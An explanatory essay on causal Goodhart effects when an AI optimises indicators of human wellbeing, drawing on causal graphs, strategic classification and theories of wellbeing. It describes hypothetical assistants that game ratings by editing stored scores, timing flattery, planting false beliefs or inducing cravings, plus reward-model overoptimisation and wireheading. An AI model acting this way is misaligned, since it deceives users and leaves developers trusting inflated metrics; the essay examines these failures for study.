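# Causal Goodhart when an AI intervenes on the indicators of human wellbeing

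## Wellbeing, its indicators and causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart is a failure in which acting on an indicator breaks the causal link that made it informative about a goal. An indicator is an observable quantity that people use to judge something they cannot observe directly. For example, a doctor may use a patient's happiness rating to judge how happy the patient is. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which began as an economist's remark about monetary policy and is now a general warning about targets. The failure becomes possible whenever an artificial intelligence (AI) system tries to raise an indicator of human wellbeing.

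Suppose an AI assistant asks its user every evening to rate the day's happiness from 0 to 10, and its developer has told it to raise that number. The user has fallen out with an old friend and keeps answering 4. The assistant could help the user write to the friend, and if the two make up, the answers may rise to 7 over some weeks. It could instead give the user several compliments five minutes before asking and get a 7 that evening. If it had write access to the file that holds the answers, it could also change the 4 to a 7.

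The record looks the same in every case. Only the reconciliation changes the user's circumstances, which are the conditions of their life, such as health, relationships, work, safety and money, apart from how they judge and report it. Flattery may make the user feel better for an hour, but it leaves the friendship broken. How much that hour counts depends on which theory of wellbeing is right. Editing the file does not affect the user at all. AI researchers call this kind of conduct wireheading. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer with applications to AI safety, describes its most intuitive form as an AI manipulating a narrow measurement channel, which then no longer measures the property that people wanted to improve.

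### Why people judge wellbeing by indicators

If the developer had told the assistant to raise the user's wellbeing instead of the number, the assistant would still have needed something observable to go by, because nobody can observe another person's wellbeing directly. The World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how their inhabitants rate their lives, defines wellbeing as an inner subjective state, the quality of a life as the person experiences it. It concludes that the only way to know how people feel is to ask them.

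Five kinds of indicator are in common use:

- Life-satisfaction ratings. Interviewers ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and the respondent picks a number from 0 to 10. A close relative is the Cantril ladder, on which respondents imagine the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and name the step where they stand.
- Momentary mood. Respondents report feelings such as enjoyment, worry or anger at a given time, or say whether they had them for much of the previous day.
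- Facial expression. People associate smiling and laughing with happiness, and a camera can record both without putting a question to anyone.
- Ratings of a product. A user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or says which of two answers is better. The judgement concerns the product, so it bears on the user's wellbeing only as far as people like what is good for them.
- Health and income records. These describe the conditions in which a person lives, whatever the person feels about them.

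Institutions disagree about how the last kind relates to the rest. In the World Happiness Report's scheme, health and wealth are good because they help people feel good, so a medical record is evidence about a cause of wellbeing. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that issues guidelines for national statistics offices, treats subjective wellbeing as one component of wellbeing, alongside income, health, skills, safety, environmental quality and social connections. On that view, a medical record describes part of wellbeing itself. The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect (feelings and moods) and eudaimonia (a sense that one's life is worthwhile and that one is competent and free to direct it).

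Under ordinary conditions, the ratings are informative. The Gallup World Poll, which supplies the World Happiness Report's data, reaches more than 100,000 people in about 140 countries in a typical year. Six variables account for over three-quarters of the variation in average life evaluations across countries and years: having someone to count on, income per head, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and freedom from corruption. The World Happiness Report presents these as correlations because causation can run both ways. For example, healthy people tend to be happier, and happier people tend to have better health later.

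Some of the six variables come from the same respondents who rate their lives, so a cheerful mood could affect both answers. To check, the analysts split each sample at random and used one half's averages to explain the other half's ratings, which weakened the effects by only 2 to 3 per cent. This method deals with individual moods but could not remove a tendency to answer cheerfully that a whole country shares.

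Governments have begun to use wellbeing indicators to guide policy as well as to track wellbeing. By 2023, according to the OECD, close to 90 per cent of its member countries collected life-satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys, and over half included some subjective measure in a national wellbeing initiative. Some of those initiatives inform how governments assess budget proposals.

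### Goodhart's law and its variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". A more familiar wording, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the target. The same paper retells a well-known case from Hanoi under French rule, where the authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. The catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

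Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. "Proxy" is their word for what is here an indicator, and they call whoever does the optimising the regulator. They distinguish four variants:

- Regressional Goodhart: picking the cases that score highest on an imperfect indicator also picks the cases with the largest errors in their favour.
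- Extremal Goodhart: pushing an indicator to extreme values leads into a region where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart: the regulator's own action changes the causal relations on which the indicator depended.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, whose goals differ from the regulator's, brings about the collapse.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, so the team gains something, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship between an indicator and its target can look sound throughout the observed range and then change sharply beyond it. For example, sleeping eight hours a day usually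 indicates better health than sleeping five, but sleeping sixteen may indicate illness.

Causal Goodhart can occur without noise, extreme values or, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, a mistaken picture of the world. They imagine a planner who uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind there, and the model will no longer apply. Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three subtypes according to which variable the regulator sets.

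### Seeing a value and setting it

A barometer gives a simple example of causal Goodhart. High air pressure tends to bring fine weather and also moves the barometer's needle, so a high reading is good reason to expect a fine day. But if someone pushes the needle up with a finger, the reading is no longer a reason to expect one, because the needle doesn't affect the weather.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, devised a notation that distinguishes the two situations. P(fine | reading = high) is the probability of fine weather given that someone observes a high reading. P(fine | do(reading = high)) is the probability given that someone has set the reading from outside. For a barometer, this equals the overall probability of fine weather. In a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, setting a variable deletes every arrow pointing into it, which Pearl calls "graph surgery". Setting the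 barometer's reading deletes the arrow from air pressure to the reading, so air pressure no longer determines it.

*Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) uses the barometer to introduce four experiments on whether people grasp the distinction between observing and intervening. In one of its causal models, substance P in an animal's blood raises the levels of substances H and X, and X raises S. H has no influence on S. All these links are certain, and P is high in half of the animals. If an observer finds that H is high, then P must be high, and so must X and S, so the probability of high S is 1. If an experimenter raises H by injection, P is still high in only half of the animals, so the probability of high S is 0.5.

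In a second model, Waldmann and Hagmayer reversed one arrow to make a causal chain from H to S, so injecting H raised S as reliably as observing high H predicted it. Participants learned the structure of each model from the initial instructions. They then learned its parameters, such as the strength of the links, from observation alone, without seeing any injections. They still gave different predictions for observed and manipulated events, in line with the structure of the model. So ordinary people can distinguish observation from manipulation when they know the causal structure.

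An intervention in the strict sense must be independent of the outcome's other causes, and it may affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a deliberate change that breaks the first condition, in which an experimenter checks the air pressure and then sets a barometer's dial to match. The dial still predicts storms, although it doesn't cause them, because the experimenter's choice depends on the pressure. Another of its examples breaks the second condition. A drug has no effect of its own, but giving it produces a placebo effect, so taking the drug is still correlated with recovery.

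By this standard, the assistant that edits the stored 4 intervenes on the rating. The assistant that helps mend the friendship intervenes instead on a cause of wellbeing, and the rating goes up because the user's life has improved.

Scott Garrabrant, who first distinguished the four variants, defined causal Goodhart as the case where the correlation between the proxy and the goal is not causal, so intervening on the proxy may fail to change the goal. "Not causal" here means that the proxy does not produce the goal. The goal may produce the proxy, as wellbeing produces a happiness rating, or a third factor may produce both, as air pressure does. Garrabrant later published a broader definition with Manheim, which covers any intervention that weakens the relationship between the proxy and the goal, including some that advance the goal.

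A small calculation shows how much worse this failure is than ordinary noise. Suppose each person's rating is their true wellbeing plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance, and that average wellbeing and the average rating are both 6. People who give a rating of 8 then have an average wellbeing of 7. Half of their apparent advantage comes from random error, which is the regressional effect, but the other half is real, so a charity that wanted to learn from happy people would do well to seek them out. Now suppose someone overwrites a randomly chosen person's rating with an 8. That person's expected wellbeing is still 6, so the change does nothing for the goal.

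The same structure can arise during an AI system's training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied reward models, which score another system's answers in place of a human judge. It gives a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model might then learn to score answers partly by their length, and a system trained against those scores would produce longer answers that were no better.

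### Present assistants and a possible future system

The question of whether an AI would game a sign of wellbeing arises in two different settings, one of which is current practice. Developers train chat assistants partly on human preferences. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for their users' wellbeing, explains that raters compare candidate responses and choose the ones they prefer, and training then makes similar responses more likely. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also uses feedback from users. Its statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals from which its models learn. OpenAI has also described testing candidate models on a small number of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

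All of these are ratings of a product, and OpenAI need not treat them as measures of how a user's life is going. They take on that role when people ask the assistant for help with their lives. *Position* notes that users increasingly seek help with relationships, moral questions, hard decisions and long-term goals, and argues that the answer people want to hear on such matters is often not the one that serves them best. It proposes that providers offer at least one widely accessible mode that users could choose and that is optimised for long-term wellbeing. The developer of such a mode would still have to decide what to measure.

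The other setting is a hypothetical system that is far more capable than any human institution and gives human welfare a small weight among its many aims. No one rates its responses with a thumbs-up button, but it would still have to judge whether people were doing well, perhaps from their reports and faces, or perhaps from a model of human minds built from such signs. It might aim to improve people's lives or only the signs. Even a small weight could have large effects, because the system would have so much power to act on whichever one it pursued. Manheim and Garrabrant point out more generally that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

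Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme classifies the two settings differently. When a developer rewards an assistant for good ratings, the developer is the regulator and the assistant is a second agent responding to an incentive, like the rat catchers of Hanoi, so a failure counts as adversarial. When a system itself aims at human welfare and acts on an indicator of it, the system is its own regulator, and its failure is causal in the strict sense. But Manheim and Garrabrant also allow that the second agent in an adversarial case can do its damage by any of the causal routes. For the person giving the rating, the mechanism is the same in both settings, because the rating has changed for some reason other than an improvement in that person's life.

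## What causal graphs say about which indicators can be gamed

A causal graph shows which variables a system could change in order to raise a rating, and which of those changes would also improve the rater's life. When people rate their own lives, the simplest graph is a chain:

circumstances → wellbeing → mood and judgement → report

Health, friendships, work and money affect how well a person's life goes. When an interviewer asks how their life is going, the person thinks back, compares what they remember with some standard, and reaches a judgement that depends partly on their mood. Then they turn the judgement into a number. Other causes also affect each step. Temperament affects wellbeing, a compliment affects mood, and a wish to please the interviewer can add a point to the answer.

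Changing a variable affects later variables in the chain but, at least in the short run, not earlier ones. The chain is based on the assumption that wellbeing is something other than a person's mood when they answer, which is false under some theories of wellbeing.

A happiness rating is a downstream indicator, because wellbeing causes it. Income and hours of sleep are upstream indicators, because they measure causes of wellbeing. Psychometricians make a similar distinction between effect items and cause items on questionnaires.

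### Three places to intervene

Each of the three subtypes of causal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish has a place on the chain.

Metric manipulation happens at the end of the causal chain, where the regulator changes only the indicator. A teacher does this by changing pupils' grades. The pupils learn nothing from the change, and the grades no longer show who has learned what, though they remain partly informative if the teacher changes only some of them. The assistant does the same thing to the happiness record when it overwrites its user's rating of 4 with a 7.

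An intermediary intervention sets a variable, such as mood, that lies between the goal and the indicator. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the goal affects the indicator only through this variable, so the two become independent once the regulator fixes it. An assistant that put all its users into the same cheerful mood, and so led them all to the same judgement, would collect ratings that carried no information about their wellbeing. Ordinary flattery lifts mood, but mood still depends partly on wellbeing, so a flattered user with good friends will probably still give a higher rating than one without.

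A shared-cause intervention acts on something that affects both the goal and the indicator. Circumstances affect wellbeing and, through it, the report. In Manheim and Garrabrant's diagram, however, the shared cause has a separate arrow to each. Company would fit that diagram if it improved people's lives and also made them smile whatever else was happening to them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skill, that skill will explain less of the difference between pupils, and the correlation between the tests will probably fall.

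Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the outcome need not be worse than before. A government that gave every citizen good health care would improve people's lives, but it might also weaken the correlation between wellbeing and happiness ratings because those lives would differ less.

### A worked example

A small model puts numbers on these routes. Let

W = C + U

R = W + B + E

W is a person's wellbeing, and R is their report of it. C is their circumstances, and U is everything else that affects their wellbeing, such as temperament or a private grief. B is reporting bias, which includes passing mood and the wish to please, and E is random error. C, U, B and E are independent, each with variance 1.

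The variance of W is then 2, the variance of R is 4, and their covariance is 2. The correlation between them is 2/√(2 × 4), or 0.71. Suppose an observer once measured wellbeing independently and regressed it on the reports. A one-point higher report would predict 2/4 = 0.5 points more wellbeing.

An agent now has 10 units of resources to use on one person. Raising C by one point takes 10 units, and raising B by one point takes 1. C might be help with a serious problem at work, and B might be praise.

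| What the agent buys | Change in report | Change in wellbeing | Gain the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point of C, at 10 units a point | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 10 points of B, at 1 unit a point | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| 0.5 points of B, at 20 units a point | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |

An agent that maximizes the report will devote all its resources to increasing bias. The report rises by 10 and wellbeing does not change, but the observer, still using the old regression, infers that wellbeing rose by 5.

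Now suppose that raising bias by one point comes to require 20 units, perhaps because people have learned to discount praise from a machine. The agent's 10 units would raise bias by only half a point, so it uses them to improve circumstances instead. Maximising the report now helps the person as much as the budget allows. The observer underestimates the gain, because the regression allows for bias and error that did not contribute to it. The arrows and the original correlation are the same as before, and only the number of units needed to raise bias has changed.

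The agent switches so abruptly because each extra point takes the same amount of resources as the last. If the amount rises steeply, the agent will both improve circumstances and add bias. For example, suppose *c* points of circumstances take 10*c*² units of resources, *b* points of bias take *b*², and the agent has 10 units. It gets the highest report by raising circumstances by about 0.3 points and bias by about 3. The person gains about 0.3 points of wellbeing, but would have gained a full point if the agent had used all 10 units on circumstances.

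In this model, the correlation between reports and wellbeing is a misleading test of whether an agent is raising bias instead of wellbeing. If the agent raises everyone's circumstances to the same high level, average wellbeing rises, but the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.58 because circumstances no longer vary. If it raises everyone's bias to the same high level instead, nobody is better off, but the correlation rises to 0.82 because bias no longer varies. The ratings would then be better than before for finding the people who most need help, but useless for judging whether life has improved.

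*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that designers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always make the target worse.

### Does being downstream make an indicator easy to game?

In the model, the upstream indicator C and the downstream indicator R both correlate with wellbeing (W) at 0.71, so survey data alone could not show which makes the better target. Interventions can show the difference, because adding a point to C adds a point to W, whereas writing an extra point into R adds nothing to W. This suggests that downstream indicators are easier to game and upstream indicators are safer, but the model does not establish that as a general rule.

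But this shows only that acting directly on a downstream indicator doesn't help the person. Whether an optimiser would do so depends on how easy it is and whether the indicator is within its reach. A developer can store the answers in a file that the assistant has no permission to change. The user's mood is much harder to put out of reach, because the assistant may affect it with every message. If better moods bring higher ratings, and higher ratings bring more reward, the assistant has what researchers call a control incentive over the user's mood.

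Work on strategic classification, which studies how people respond to algorithms that judge them, supports the emphasis on price. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model people who want a score above a firm's threshold. Each person can improve, manipulate or do nothing, much as a student can study for an exam, cheat or leave things as they are. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score further. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that people's behaviour falls into one of three patterns, and that the relative cost and effectiveness of the two actions alone determine which:

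- If improvement is cheap, people some way below the threshold improve and people just below it manipulate.
- If improvement has a moderate cost, people far from the threshold who act at all manipulate, people nearer to it improve, and people just below it manipulate.
- If improvement is expensive, everyone who acts manipulates.

Moving the threshold changes what each person does but not the overall pattern. In all three patterns, people just below the threshold take the easy but uncertain route because they need only a small boost.

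These results concern people who game an institution, but the same reasoning applies if an AI replaces the applicant and a user's rating replaces the score. Suppose a developer rewarded an assistant each time a user's rating reached 7. Under the model, the assistant would flatter a user at 6 and, if real help were easy enough to give, help a user at 4. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also find that, under further assumptions, a firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher threshold. When improvement is easy enough, the higher threshold leads more people to improve. It also leads more people who were already qualified to manipulate their scores, because their honest scores are no longer high enough.

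If manipulation takes enough resources, a downstream indicator such as a report can be the better target, because it responds to every cause of wellbeing, including causes that nobody thought to list. Suppose in the worked example that raising U by a point takes 5 units of resources, raising C by a point takes 10 and raising B by a point takes 20. An agent that maximises the report will use its 10 units on U, perhaps by helping the user through a bereavement that appears in no official record, and wellbeing will rise by 2. An agent that maximises C will improve the user's circumstances, which will raise wellbeing by only 1.

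Much of the literature on strategic classification nevertheless favours upstream indicators. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, explains the usual reasoning using models in which some features are causal, so that changing them changes a person's true qualifications, and the rest are proxies. In these models, changing a causal feature is improvement and changing a proxy is gaming.

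*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) analyses a bank that decides on loans using only causal features. In its example, income affects whether an applicant repays, while education predicts repayment only because socioeconomic background influences both. A bank that rewards education encourages applicants to spend effort on something that won't help them repay. Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors once applicants are willing to spend enough effort. This classifier requires more than most applicants would need to be able to repay, so anyone who meets its requirements will repay, whatever their background.

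The proof assumes that enough effort on the causal features can secure a good outcome for anyone. That may be reasonable for loans, but it is doubtful for wellbeing, since some grief or depression may outweigh any improvement in circumstances. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) raises the more practical difficulty that sorting features into causal and non-causal beforehand requires domain knowledge that is often unavailable. The paper proposes a model without this division, in which manipulation and improvement can both occur and the deployed classifier affects where manipulation happens.

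### How upstream indicators fail

An upstream indicator usually covers one cause among many. In the worked example, an agent that maximises C has no reason to take U into account. Manheim and Garrabrant call this case "ignored additional cause". They class the errors from selecting on such an indicator as regressional or extremal, because those errors don't depend on an intervention.

Interventions can make the problem worse if pursuing one cause of wellbeing reduces another. Someone can raise their income by working every evening and lose their friends as a result, without having gamed the income measure. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for this by separating whether a feature is causal from whether changing it is desirable. In its health example, alcohol consumption and diet affect cholesterol, and a doctor would like the patient to drink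 less. The paper notes that changing other causal features may be undesirable, even where it would not count as gaming.

An agent can also game an indicator that is a cause of wellbeing, by raising it in a way that cancels the usual benefit. Suppose a developer scores an AI assistant on how many hours its user sleeps, because people who sleep longer, within limits, tend to feel better. The assistant persuades the user to take a sedative every night. The user sleeps longer, but their wellbeing may not improve if the drug leaves them groggy all morning. Giving the sedative is not an intervention on sleep in the strict sense, because the drug also affects wellbeing in ways that don't go through sleep.

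Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* describes a general class of such failures. An agent learns a causal graph that would have been correct, except that the agent's own action has effects through side channels the graph omits. Strictly speaking, this can't happen if the graph is complete. The agent's graph lacked an arrow from the drug to the groggy morning.

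Even a true cause of wellbeing has to be recorded before anyone can use it as a score, and the record is an effect of that cause. Mateusz draws the relation as a chain from intervention to target to measure. For example, sleep leads to an entry in a tracker's log, and income leads to a figure on a tax return. If writing a false entry is easier than adding an hour of sleep, an agent that maximises the log will write false entries. Long life is a fact about people's health, but records of it can also be wrong. Mateusz gives the example of the "blue zones", regions famous for the number of people said to live past 100. More recent evidence suggests that many of the reported ages resulted from poor record-keeping, which left room for fraud.

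A developer may also mistake a symptom for a cause. Medical researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques in the brain help cause Alzheimer's disease, and they developed drugs to remove them. Mateusz notes that the plaques may be only a symptom, in which case removing them may not help the patient. Similarly, an indicator that a developer believes is upstream of wellbeing may turn out to be downstream of it. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that people regularly get causes wrong even in policy systems simpler than those advanced AI would face, and that the perverse effects may become obvious only after long delays.

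### When raising an indicator does harm

In the worked example, buying bias wastes the budget but leaves the person no worse off. Diverting money that was already improving wellbeing does harm. Suppose a city spends 10 units a year to keep its residents' circumstances one point better than they would otherwise be. An agent that moves this money to bias, at the original prices, will raise the average report by 9 points and lower average wellbeing by 1 point.

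Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies this kind of harm in a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The state of the world consists of several features, and its true value depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Resources are limited, so the features compete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an optimiser maximising the proxy settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise the optimiser could move some resources from an omitted feature to a measured one and get a higher score.

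Neth's example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources are limited by 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. True value is highest when both features are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that maximises only happiness will push *x* to 4.25 and *y* to 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a loss of 1.75 if both features started at 3, but a gain of 0.25 if both started at 2.

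Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a mathematical condition under which, they claimed, proxy optimisation eventually does harm. Neth objects that their theorem shows only that true value would fall if the neglected features could sink low enough, and in a particular case they may be unable to. Their condition also excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two replacements:

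- Minimal Balance: in every best possible state, at least one of the neglected features is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then fails to reach the best state, though it may still improve on the present.
- Actual Balance: at least one neglected feature is above its minimum now, and any feasible state in which that feature was at its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

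Actual Balance is plausible for wellbeing if the proxy is, say, income and the neglected feature is friendship, because few people would accept a life without friends for any salary they could earn. However, the result applies only to the long run and gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins.

A happiness report fits the model less well, because it responds to wellbeing rather than omitting it. But an agent that can write the report directly can raise the score without improving wellbeing. Wellbeing then becomes a neglected feature, and the agent has a reason to let it fall if it competes for resources with whatever the agent uses to control the report. A scale that stops at 10 limits the danger, because the theorem assumes that increasing a measured feature always raises the score.

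*Constructing Goodhart* also argues that the harm depends on the starting point. In its example, a nail factory is judged by the number of nails it makes. If the factory's mould is producing giant, useless nails, shrinking it will give more and better nails. The target does damage once the factory has made every improvement it can without a trade-off, because making more nails then means making them smaller or weaker. Economists call such a state Pareto-optimal, and according to the essay, most real systems probably start from one. By this reasoning, a crude happiness target could help a person whose obvious problems nobody has tackled, but harm someone who has already arranged their life with care.

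Another group of results looks at the error in the indicator. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of strong optimisation depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. They treated the goal and the discrepancy as independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and distinguish four outcomes as an optimiser selects cases with ever higher scores:

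- No Goodhart: the indicator stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation between them goes to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the expected value of the goal stays below some limit short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls towards its minimum.

When the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, selecting for higher scores still raises the expected goal. For example, if the goal has variance 2 and an independent discrepancy has variance 1, cases selected for scores above a high threshold *m* have an expected goal of about two-thirds of *m*. As *m* rises, the scores become less useful for telling which of the selected cases is best, but the average goal among those cases keeps rising.

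Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example of the strong case. The discrepancy has a heavy tail, so very large errors are fairly common, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for a high score then mostly selects for error. If the tail has a shape parameter of *b*, the expected goal falls in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b* − 1) as the threshold *m* rises. With *b* = 3, a tenfold increase in an already high threshold divides the expected goal by about 100. A lighter tail makes the fall steeper in this construction. A wellbeing indicator would behave similarly if the highest happiness ratings came mainly from people in great trouble, such as those having a manic episode.

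These theorems describe selection among existing cases, so they don't cover an agent that sets the indicator. The same system can do both. An assistant that drafts a hundred replies and sends the one it expects to be rated highest is selecting among drafts, but it also intervenes on the user by sending one. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, add causal structure to the formal analysis and conclude that a learner which ignores that structure can end up with a proxy misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish an ordinary confounder, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascade.

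A wellbeing indicator that has worked well with a weak AI may fail with a more capable one, which has more ways to get a high score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes, such as a model of human preferences learned from people's choices. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will produce a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right limits on its capabilities produces valuable results.

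Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies only if perfect pursuit of an arbitrary objective would leave the world far worse than leaving it alone. They motivate this condition with a humanoid robot. If an untrained network chose its movements, the robot would probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that scored highest. An objective learned from people's happiness ratings would be far from random, and how strongly the theorem bears on it depends on how much information the ratings contain about people's real preferences.

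## Philosophical arguments on when changing a mind counts as gaming the measure

The causal chain from wellbeing to mood to report separates wellbeing from mood. If they are the same, an assistant that lifts its user's mood has improved the user's wellbeing, and the higher rating that follows is accurate. So we cannot tell from a causal graph whether the assistant gamed the rating unless we know what the rating was meant to measure.

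### Four theories of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is merely useful to them or morally admirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, it has become standard to divide theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Life-satisfaction views are worth considering alongside them because many official surveys include questions about life satisfaction.

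Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure seems good to most people, and hedonists ask how anything could benefit someone who never enjoyed it. Jeremy Bentham valued pleasures by their duration and intensity. Critics reply that a barely conscious oyster with faint pleasures would then have a better life than any human if it lived long enough. Some hedonists accept that conclusion. John Stuart Mill avoided it by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, though critics doubt that his theory is still hedonism.

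Life-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it is satisfied with it as a whole. Satisfaction is a judgement as well as a feeling, so someone in pain can be satisfied with their life and someone cheerful can be dissatisfied. L. W. Sumner, who developed a well-known version in 1996, added that the satisfaction must be informed and autonomous, so satisfaction that rests on delusion or indoctrination doesn't count.

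Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted this idea partly because they can observe what people choose, whereas pleasure is hidden and hard to compare between people. The simplest version considers only a person's present desires, while another adds up satisfied desires over a whole life. Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug raises a problem for the second version. The drug is free and always available. It gives no pleasure, but every morning it produces a strong desire for another dose. Someone who takes it will satisfy thousands of extra desires without living any better. An AI could do the same to people by giving them cravings it can easily satisfy.

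Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Others ask what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. A monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may want to stay only because he has no idea what life outside is like.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things benefit people for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Friendship and knowledge are typical examples, and some lists include pleasure and autonomy. Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, under which friendship benefits only those who want or enjoy it.

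### Five ways to raise a rating

The user who has fallen out with an old friend and rates each day at 4 can illustrate how these theories differ. An assistant could raise that rating in five ways:

- Falsify the report, by changing the stored 4 to a 7.
- Instil rosy beliefs, by telling the user that the friend has forgiven them when the friend has not.
- Lower the user's standards, by persuading them that few adults have close friends and that they should expect less.
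- Raise the user's mood directly, with praise or, in more extreme cases, by stimulating the brain.
- Improve circumstances, by helping the two friends make up.

The table gives the immediate effect of each action. "Indicator only" means that the rating rises and wellbeing does not.

| Action | Hedonism | Life satisfaction | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify the report | Indicator only | Indicator only | Indicator only | Indicator only |
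| Instil rosy beliefs | Wellbeing rises while the beliefs give pleasure | Wellbeing rises, unless satisfaction must be informed | Indicator only, if the user wants a real reconciliation | Indicator only, apart from any pleasure; a false belief may count as a harm |
| Lower standards | Wellbeing rises if the disappointment fades | Wellbeing rises, unless satisfaction must be autonomous | Disputed: the old desire is unmet, but the new one is met | Indicator only, apart from any pleasure |
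| Raise mood directly | Wellbeing rises while the mood lasts | Indicator only, unless the user's settled view of their life changes | Wellbeing rises if the user wants the mood | A gain if pleasure is on the list |
| Improve circumstances | Wellbeing rises if the user feels better | Wellbeing rises if the user judges their life to be better | Wellbeing rises if the user wanted the change | Wellbeing rises if the change adds something on the list |

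The theories agree only about the falsified report, which they all count as gaming. A change in circumstances can also fail to benefit someone on every theory. For example, a promotion that someone neither wanted nor enjoys, and that takes them away from their friends, may not benefit them.

A hedonist regards a better mood as the good itself, but can still object when an assistant times flattery to influence a rating. Suppose praise lifts the user's mood from 4 to 7 for one of their 16 waking hours, and the user then rates the whole day at 7. The day's average mood has risen by 3/16, or about 0.2 points, but the rating has risen by 3, so it exaggerates a real gain in pleasure about sixteen times.

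"Lower standards" can mean two changes that a questionnaire can't distinguish, because both can lead the user to answer 7. The user may come to use the scale differently, giving a 7 to the kind of day that used to get a 5. This is a response shift, and it changes only the answer. Or the user may come to ask less of life and so feel less disappointed, which a hedonist would count as a benefit.

In practice, the theories often imply the same verdict because false beliefs tend to cause harm later. The user will eventually phone the friend and learn the truth, and a hedonist will count the distress. The theories differ most over a pleasant illusion that never ends.

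### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described such an illusion in 1974 and refined it in 1989. A machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. You would enter for life and would not remember entering. Trustworthy aliens run the machines and offer them to everyone, so you don't need to stay outside to help other people. A hedonist should conclude that the machine would improve an average life. Nozick thought that entering would be a mistake because people want to do certain things and be a certain way, as well as have the experience of doing so.

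Most people who consider Nozick's experience machine refuse it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of 79 students given Nozick's 1974 case chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 71 per cent did the same in a shorter version from *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven 2018). That study also compared the machine with less disruptive offers, including a pill. The comparison matters because someone may refuse the machine to keep their present life rather than because they object to illusion.

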